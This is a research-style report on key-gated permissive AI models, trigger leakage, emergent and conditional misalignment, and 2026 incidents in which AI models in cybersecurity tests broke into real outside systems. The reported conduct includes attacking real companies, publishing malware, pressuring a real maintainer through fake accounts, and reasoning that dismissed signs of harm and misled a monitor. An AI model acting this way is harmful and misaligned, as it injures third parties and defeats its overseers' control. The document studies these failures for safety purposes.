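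*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) criticizes password locks on these grounds and removes the secret. The provider identifies the customer in the usual way and, for each feature the customer hasn't paid for, attaches an adapter that makes the model refuse requests for it. Ten features need only ten adapters, whereas training a separate model for every combination of them would take 1,023 models. Attaching several adapters at once initially made the model refuse everything, so the researchers limited the adapters' combined strength. They report that the model refused all requests for locked features, and that fewer than 5% of attempts to get around the lock with clever prompts succeeded. However, because the lock is added to an unrestricted model, anyone who stole the original weights would have every feature.

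Another weakness is that no proof guarantees a learned gate will work. Unlike encryption, a trained lock depends on statistical patterns in the model's behavior, and researchers can test only a sample of the prompts on which it might fail. IdentityLock's results of 1% on one test and 19.5% on another show how much the outcome can depend on the sample. The argument for key-gated routing is a partial exception, but it covers only the choice of adapter and doesn't guarantee what that adapter will write. Designs that place the gate where prompts can't affect it and switch whole modules on or off avoid some of this uncertainty.

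The most serious weakness of locking a dangerous capability behind a key is that the capability remains in the weights. The 2024 study showed that someone who obtains the weights doesn't need the key. Yan acknowledges that SpanKey fails if an attacker has the weights and a small amount of labeled data.

Designers of these locks reply that their adversary can only send prompts. He and colleagues accept that someone who holds the weights can reopen a locked feature by fine-tuning, but note that customers of a hosted service don't hold them. This is a reasonable answer for a model on the provider's own machines, provided that nobody steals the weights and the provider doesn't let customers fine-tune the locked model. Some providers sell fine-tuning, and they would have to withhold it for locked models. Limiting the number of training examples wouldn't help much, because so few demonstrations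 were enough to open the models in the 2024 and 2025 studies.

Even where the reply holds, it addresses only the capability left in the weights. Someone who can only send prompts can still use a borrowed key or happen to send a request that the gate handles badly. The provider could also more simply choose the model or adapter by account. A learned key is then most useful as a second secret, in case someone steals the account login. IdentityLock was designed for this purpose, since its users can't change how the provider's login works.

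The reply doesn't cover the security firm in the earlier examples. An administrator who can copy the weights from the firm's servers could remove the lock, and the dishonest employee doesn't need to remove it because the firm gave her the key.

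## Whether trained behavior stays with its trigger

A developer who trains a model to be permissive when given a key will test it with and without the key. Users also write prompts that fall between these cases, such as ones that resemble authorized prompts but lack the key. If the model is permissive there too, people can use the capability without stealing a key or copying the weights. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers train unwanted behavior into a model under one condition and look for it under others.

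### Emergent misalignment

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT‑4o on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it act against the goals and values its developers intended in a broad range of situations.

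The researchers also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models behaved normally on the standard test. The difference probably came from what each request implied about the assistant. Writing flawed code for a security class is helpful, while slipping the same flaws into a customer's program is a betrayal, and a model that learns to betray customers may generalize to other kinds of harm.

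The standard test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another model grades the answers. After training on the insecure code, GPT‑4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. When the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble programming tasks, the rate rose to 65%. The bad behavior had spread well beyond coding but was still more common when prompts resembled it.

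### Inoculation prompting

A developer can try to stop the spread by asking for the unwanted behavior during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. The researchers wanted only the capitals, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training. GPT‑4.1 then answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

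The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model chooses between a Spanish and an English answer and gives the Spanish one probability *p*. A training step on a Spanish example raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.01 without the instruction, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction raises *p* to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, and the model's general habits change much less. These numbers are invented, but the explanation fits the experiments, in which an instruction that describes the unwanted behavior works but an irrelevant one doesn't.

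Inoculation also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the same instruction, which described the assistant as malicious, with three datasets. It greatly reduced broad misalignment in each case, and the models still learned the narrow task.

However, the unwanted behavior was still in the model. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other instructions, including one about writing secure code. They suggest that the model may learn to show the behavior only when something in the context triggers it. Inoculation would then accidentally produce a gate much like that of a password-locked model. But password training includes examples of what to do when the password is missing, while inoculation usually supplies only examples with the instruction and relies on the model to behave as before without it.

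### Behavior that standard tests missed

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They worked mainly with GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 and repeated some experiments on DeepSeek‑V3.1 and Qwen3‑32B. All three remedies seemed to succeed on the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the training examples, misaligned answers came back, which they call conditional misalignment.

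| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT‑4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT‑4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT‑4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT‑4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
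| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT‑4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The recipe experiment is the closest to a deliberate gate, because its training data included both poisonous recipes with fish and safe recipes without it. Even so, the model sometimes gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to food when a question mentioned a fishing trip or the maritime industry. A tester who didn't know that fish was the trigger would have had little reason to try such questions.

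Of the remedies, later training on harmless conversations left the fewest misaligned answers, at 0.41%. The teaching example had a much weaker effect on GPT‑4o than on GPT‑4.1, and only 0.3% of GPT‑4o's answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned teaching. How much the behavior leaks therefore depends on the model and the remedy.

Inoculation gave the most erratic results. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, a model without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the inoculation instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some instructions that shared only a few words with the original also brought back the Hitler persona, as did some with the opposite meaning. With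 one of these instructions, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a differently worded inoculation instruction, only close copies of it brought the persona back.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. The remedies mostly reverse the general shift, which is what the standard test measures.

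### A trigger with no ordinary meaning

Ordinary words make poor triggers because users write them for other reasons. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by inventing a token whose only meaning would be the one they taught the model. A developer can also block the model from generating such a token, which prevents it from putting itself into the unsafe mode.

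The researchers taught the new token's meaning during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained a model with 120 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of artificial documents. These described AI systems that behave unsafely in a quarantine mode, marked by the new token, and normally everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the new token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

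The method worked partly. The model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but hadn't read the documents. On six tests of broader misalignment, the average rate fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The researchers then told the model that it was in quarantine, simulation or sandbox mode, using the ordinary English words and never the new token:

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
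|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The word "quarantine" was enough to undo the entire reduction in risky advice. The wording alone doesn't explain this result, because the rates were 0.00 and 0.02 under all four prompts before the risky-advice training. The training had tied the behavior to a range of prompts related to the token.

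A behavior tied to a random password might appear less often when the password is absent. In this experiment, the documents had taught the model that the new token meant nearly the same thing as the English word, and the test prompts closely resembled some of the training prompts. The experiment therefore shows that an unusual token doesn't isolate a behavior by itself, particularly when the developer has taught the model what the token means.

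The gate was also hard to tune. Misalignment fell as O'Brien and colleagues increased the documents to 300 million tokens, then rose as they added more. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of risky advice was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the best model in that series. The settings that worked for the 120-billion-weight model did not work for one with 30 billion weights and gave mixed results for one with 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting did as well or better in most comparisons.

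In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model both for risky advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. The bad behavior became partly tied to those instructions, so misalignment rose when test questions included similar ones, even without the token. A model can learn to respond to anything that regularly appears alongside the trigger its developer chose.

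### Likeness inside the model

It is hard to say in advance which prompts will act as triggers, because an instruction to write secure code doesn't look much like one to be malicious. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared prompts by their effect inside the model instead of their wording. Just before a model starts its answer, the list of numbers that makes up its internal state reflects everything in the prompt. If **a** is the average of these lists over the training prompts and **b** is the list for a new prompt, their cosine similarity is

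**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if **a** is (3, 4), then a prompt that produces (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one that produces (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

Kwon and colleagues inoculated two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights, against the broad misalignment caused by several kinds of bad advice. With an empty system prompt, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average. With the inoculation instruction they did so 48.1% of the time, and other prompts fell between these rates. The researchers then ranked the prompts by how much of the behavior they brought back and checked how well each kind of similarity predicted the ranking. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction:

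| Behavior and model | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text measure failed for capital letters partly because an instruction not to capitalize is worded much like an instruction to capitalize. The two instructions were much easier to tell apart by the model's internal states.

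A developer with access to the weights could use this measure to find risky prompts before release. But the results are correlations from one model family and two behaviors. They don't show that the internal state causes the behavior to return, and a low similarity score wouldn't prove that a prompt is safe.

### Why a learned gate is likely to leak

These experiments support a more general argument:

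1. A model learns its gate from a finite number of examples.
2. It therefore responds to prompts that are like the trigger, and not only to the trigger itself.
3. Ordinary use contains prompts that are like the trigger.
4. So some of the gated behavior will appear in ordinary use.

The number of examples is always finite, but a designer can sometimes make the gate simple enough to check completely, as in key-gated routing, where only the first token of the prompt matters. Nobody could completely check a gate that depends on the whole prompt. Adding examples of near misses should make such a gate more precise, as training on wrong keys did for SpanKey. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that more training material can also make a boundary worse.

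The fish recipes, the quarantine cues and the internal states give good support to the claim about likeness, but how closely a prompt must resemble the trigger varies widely. SudoLM's models rejected every wrong key in tests, and with one of the two Hitler inoculations, only near copies of the instruction brought out the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT‑4.1 to give wrong trivia answers, using answers the model itself had written under the inoculation instruction. Afterwards, neither a harmless instruction with similar wording nor one with the opposite meaning brought out misalignment.

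A developer might also avoid a text trigger. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put the unwanted behavior into one adapter and attached it while training a second adapter on the task. They then discarded the first adapter. The simplest version of this method still left some unexpected triggers, but they were far fewer and weaker than with inoculation prompting. Versions that preserved more of the wanted behavior left more unexpected triggers. Inputs that resemble a trigger are therefore a real risk, but a developer can't know how large the risk is for a particular gate without testing.

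Some triggers are more likely than others to resemble text that appears in ordinary use. Users will almost never type something that resembles a random string of ten tokens. But suppose the security firm's model becomes permissive when the system prompt describes an authorized penetration test. Students with practice servers, training course writers and testers without approval all write similar descriptions for honest reasons. If, for illustration, 1% of a million requests resemble the trigger and the model answers 5% of those permissively, it gives 500 permissive answers to people without authorization. An attacker can get permissive answers at a much higher rate, because after discovering what kind of description works, they can use it in every request.

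The conclusion is only that some behavior will leak, so the amount may still be tolerable. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. These models also became misaligned more broadly. Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and the company began using it to train Claude.

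Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why Anthropic's results were better than most of theirs. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, which in the trivia experiment reduced misalignment under the exact inoculation instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. When Dubiński and colleagues added reasoning to DeepSeek‑V3.1's training examples, misalignment under the exact instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning made clear that the user wanted a wrong answer. Cheating on a test may also be less closely associated with malice than writing insecure code or adopting a Nazi persona.

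Anthropic's figure is encouraging, but it measures behavior without the training instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the trained behavior a similar instruction would bring back. Another Anthropic experiment had a related problem. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. A reduction of that size also wouldn't be enough for a lock on dangerous capabilities.

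### From unwanted behavior to approved behavior

These experiments tied bad advice, insecure code, lies and writing habits to triggers, not permissive behavior that a developer had approved. They mostly used models much smaller or older than those that providers offered to security professionals in late 2026. The training runs were also small compared with commercial ones. The results are good evidence that a model can show a trained behavior without its trigger, but they don't show how often a professionally trained permissive model would do so.

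Approved behavior may leak less outside its trigger. There is a legitimate reason to help a penetration tester, as there was in the teaching example, where the leak was 7.1% for GPT‑4.1 and 0.3% for GPT‑4o. A developer would also include many training examples in which the model refuses when the trigger is absent, which most of the inoculation experiments lacked.

But those teaching results include only misaligned answers, such as hostile remarks about women. A permissive model could fail less conspicuously, by politely giving unapproved users help meant only for approved ones. The standard questions about quick money and boredom wouldn't detect this. A useful test would be to request sensitive help under many descriptions that fall just short of the authorized setting, and compare the answers with the ordinary model's.

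### Permissive tuning and refusals in other fields

Permissive behavior can also spread from one subject to another. A provider that trains a model to refuse less in cybersecurity wants it to refuse as firmly as before in virology. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested this kind of spread directly. They reduced refusals in one field at a time in two models with about 7 billion weights, Mistral and Qwen, then measured refusals in seven fields. One of the two fields they loosened was cybersecurity. The other was a broad category they call safety, which they drew from public tests of harmful requests. The table gives refusal scores out of 100 for five of the seven fields:

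| Field tested | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity loosened | Mistral, safety loosened | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity loosened | Qwen, safety loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |

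Loosening refusals on cybersecurity had fairly limited effects on other fields. Mistral lost 30 points on safety and Qwen lost 7, while most other scores barely changed. Loosening refusals in the broad safety category reduced them almost everywhere, and cybersecurity refusals nearly disappeared. Mushtaq and colleagues had found a matching pattern in Mistral's internal representations before they changed the model. Its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, while its representation of safety overlapped with all the other fields. As with Kwon's prompts, the behavior spread furthest between things that the model represented similarly.

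This suggests that a provider should define the permissive field narrowly and check neighboring fields first. Less reassuringly, making a model more permissive in cybersecurity had its largest effect on the field that contained general harmful requests. The tests also didn't measure virology separately, so they can't show whether a model made permissive for penetration testers would become more helpful with dangerous pathogens.

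The researchers repaired much of the damage from loosening safety by adding refusals in the other fields to the training data. In the best case, Mistral's bias score returned to 96 and its cybersecurity score rose to 99, above the original 67, while its safety score stayed at 28. Qwen recovered less, reaching 85 on bias and 75 on cybersecurity with the same method.

Other work finds that refusals weaken even when the training has a different aim. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on cybersecurity data improved models' knowledge of the subject but reduced their resistance to several kinds of misuse. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for a particular field commonly lowers a model's refusal rate substantially. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*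 that harmful training data unrelated to programming also weakened a coding model's refusals to write malicious code.

Tian and colleagues propose a defense for providers that fine-tune models on customers' data. The provider adds eight fixed safety examples that the customer can't change. For each example, the method keeps the probabilities for the answer's first token close to the original model's. It also trains the model on the complete refusal, because a model can start to refuse and then comply. Across their tests, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The defense aims to preserve refusals in general. The paper doesn't test whether it can preserve them in every field except one, as a provider of a permissive model would need.

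Little public evidence exists about the commercial permissive models. OpenAI's system card for the ordinary GPT‑5.5, which reports its safety tests, gives separate scores for subjects such as violence, extremism and self-harm. OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber includes no such results. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that a system card for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber would follow later. A search of system cards and papers from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of either Cyber model with its ordinary counterpart on refusals outside cybersecurity. Anthropic avoids this side effect by relaxing the classifiers around the model without changing the model itself, so the model's own refusals stay the same.

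## Models that misjudge whether they are authorized

A permissive model that is meant to act only with authorization can still attack a stranger if it wrongly believes it is authorized. This can happen without stolen weights or a forged key, because an honest tester may describe the setting incorrectly or the model may misread a correct description. In 2026, models from several companies attacked real systems during security tests, and investigators studied in detail how some of those models had judged their situation.

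### Mistakes about the setting

The security firm from the earlier examples could meet three kinds of mistake:

- False statement: the prompt says that the model is on a closed practice network, but a technician has left the network connected to the internet.
- Misapplied statement: the prompt correctly names the client, Alder Dental, and the model attacks an unrelated company with the same name.
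- Discounted evidence: the model finds signs that contradict the prompt, such as the records of real patients, and explains them away.

Testers can prevent a false statement by checking the network, and a precise list of addresses makes a misapplied statement less likely. It is harder for them to stop a model from discounting evidence, because that fault lies in the model's reasoning. All three problems can occur in one session.

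### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30.

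That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

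All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular built the environments. The models ran without cyber safeguards, as is usual in tests of full ability, but they had their ordinary safety training. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. No prompt listed the systems that the model was allowed to attack.

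| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Recognized a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | Obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data, and altered user records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public source of Python software | Said repeatedly that it was in a simulation | 15 outside systems installed the package, and the model entered a security company's database |
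| Internal research model | Looked for other targets after its own shut down | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it recognized a real company | Broke into one outside company's system |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Looked for other targets after accidentally cutting off its own | Treated the systems it found as part of the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information |

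Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it lost its target, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried seven more times during the session.

A false statement about the network led to all four incidents. Opus 4.7 also misapplied a statement that was correct, since the exercise did have a target with roughly that name. Mythos 5 and the research model discounted evidence.

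The three incidents found in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. That rate is weak evidence of what a model does once its task has gone wrong. Opus 4.7 had spent most of the session attacking its intended target without success, and two of the other models had lost their targets.

### Incidents at other organizations

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found 19 actions beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs in late July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, to accept it.

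Nobody had told these models that they were offline. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute deliberately gave them internet access and did not tell them to avoid using it. Mythos 5 still referred to the people it was attacking as personas. The institute said publicly that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", The Record reported.

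Meta's case was more like Anthropic's. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* records that a misconfiguration gave a Meta model unintended internet access in a test run with Irregular, and that the model exploited a flaw in a real company's service. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta questioning the company's containment and how it authorizes reduced safeguards for tests.

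OpenAI's models were in an isolated environment and escaped through a previously unknown flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents (models that work through many steps on their own) coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. These models failed to stay inside a boundary, whereas Anthropic's models used an opening they had been told did not exist.

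Google disclosed in September that its model had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. UK AISI's study of its own incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), lists Google's case among the attacks on real targets but doesn't say what the model had been told.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models had been told they were offline, so they treated what they found as simulated, "arguably reasonably". Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then known, had stopped by itself.

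By September, Anthropic had revised its view and described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which is reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which is pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Even the research model's stop looked like luck, because when investigators reran the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

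The two readings are compatible. Anthropic still holds that isolation would have prevented the incidents, and the September experiments show that the models were poor at noticing when isolation had failed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. A search in early December 2026 found no published report of that investigation. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's August report, so it doesn't settle which reading deserves more weight.

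### How much the evidence should have counted

Practice networks often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that a model has left the exercise. The prompt was also a good reason to expect a simulation. Enough signs of a real network should still outweigh it. If *r* is how many times likelier a sign is on the real internet than in a simulation, then

odds that the network is real, after the sign = odds before × *r*.

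Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees three signs that are each ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The first sign raises the probability that the network is real from 1% to 9%, the second to 50%, and the third to 91%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the signs are independent. They may not be, because someone who builds a convincing fake of one part of the internet may well have faked the others.

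Biased reasoning gives too little weight to signs that the target is real, while recklessness affects how a model acts on its estimate of that chance. If attacking a stranger is 999 times as bad as abandoning a harmless exercise, a model should stop once the chance that the target is real exceeds one in a thousand. This is the same calculation that explained cautious classifiers.

Anthropic's investigators paused a copy of Mythos 5's session and asked for the probability that its target was real outside infrastructure. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was proceeding. Even 1% would be ten times the threshold in this example.

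### Evidence seen alone and in context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize the signs, Anthropic showed each result from the session to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original session, the model had clearly labeled only three results, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

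The research model showed a smaller gap. Copies judged 66% of the evidence from its main period of deliberation to be real, compared with 31% in the session itself.

Part of this gap could be legitimate, since the copies hadn't read the prompt saying there was no internet. The UK study is stronger on this point because it checks whether the models' reasons were valid. Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer in their incident was real and listed 15 kinds of invalid reason in the answers. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many programmers do. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Every invalid reason favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors.

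Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in response to 13% of ordinary follow-up questions, but 27% of those described as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Interpretability tools showed weak signs of doubt that the model didn't express, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

### Rerunning the sessions with changes

The investigators could also cut a transcript at a chosen point, change what the model had seen, and let it continue many times. For longer reruns, another model simulated the responses of the outside systems. Rerunning a session is a better test of what drives the model's behavior than asking the model, although the rerun starts from a session that has already gone wrong.

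Stronger evidence that the network was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. Adding such evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, about the same as without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

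A reminder of the permitted scope worked well only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one further turn of its own work, and in 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An authorization written at the start of a session that lasts many hours may therefore lose much of its effect, at least for this model.

Opus 4.7 already said that its target was real, so the investigators tested whether clues about permission would matter more than clues about realism. This is how often it acted against the real company:

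| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice from the system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The model responded to a lack of authorization when something pointed it out, but it hardly ever checked on its own, questioning ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. It had inferred permission from a similar name and from being able to reach the site.

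Models on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The UK investigators, Järviniemi and colleagues, edited Mythos 5's summary to say that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, the model usually responded, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the summary included a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it continued in three of 25. An instruction in the operator's prompt might be more effective than one in a summary, but a binding that fails in three of 25 cases is a poor one for a model that can break into computers.

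Six of the seven models in that experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when questioned separately, that the attack would harm real people. A model's answer about whether an action is acceptable therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will take that action.

### How newer models behave

Both organizations built simulated exercises to test a wider range of models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. UK AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

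| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT‑5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |

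Mythos 5 stands out in both tests. The results for Mythos 5.1 differ between the two tests by a factor of about a hundred, so the figures depend heavily on the scenario and on what the testers count. The rates from Anthropic's automated tester are probably higher than a fixed exercise would give, because it tried to bring out bad behavior.

These tests are also hard to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested, which is difficult to avoid. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In 89% of the UK runs, GPT‑6 Astra stated that its results were fabricated. The true rate of attacks on real systems might therefore be lower. But the newer Claude models also suspected a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended) more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only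 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much the newer models have improved and how much they have become better at recognizing tests.

Training seems to make a difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the version without these exercises, largely because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more exercises of this kind averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, where 1 is the best score, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it suspects that training mostly in simulations may incline models to conclude they are in one.

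### What a model can be asked to judge

A model can reasonably be expected to follow an explicit prohibition, notice that a target isn't on its list, and stop when it can't say who gave permission. Opus 4.7's answers suggest that it could have reached the right conclusion if something had prompted it to ask. Questioning helped less with Mythos 5. When investigators confronted it about harm it had admitted was possible, it stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7% of cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

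Letting the model end a broken task without penalty may work better. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to allow this, the model ended the task in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Later in the session, while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it ended the task in 40% of reruns.

The wording of a request alone doesn't show whether a claim of authorization is true. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had posed as authorized testers to get a model's help. Someone outside the conversation has to verify the user's identity and authorization.

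### What has to be enforced around the model

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Automated monitors can help, but biased reasoning may mislead them too. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews sessions after they end, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the model's reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed, because the reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

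Fable 5's classifiers would have almost immediately blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but they would also have blocked the legitimate exercise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a filter that checks each action before it happens. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that session looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

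On August 31, Anthropic set out new practices for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to commit to the following:

| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
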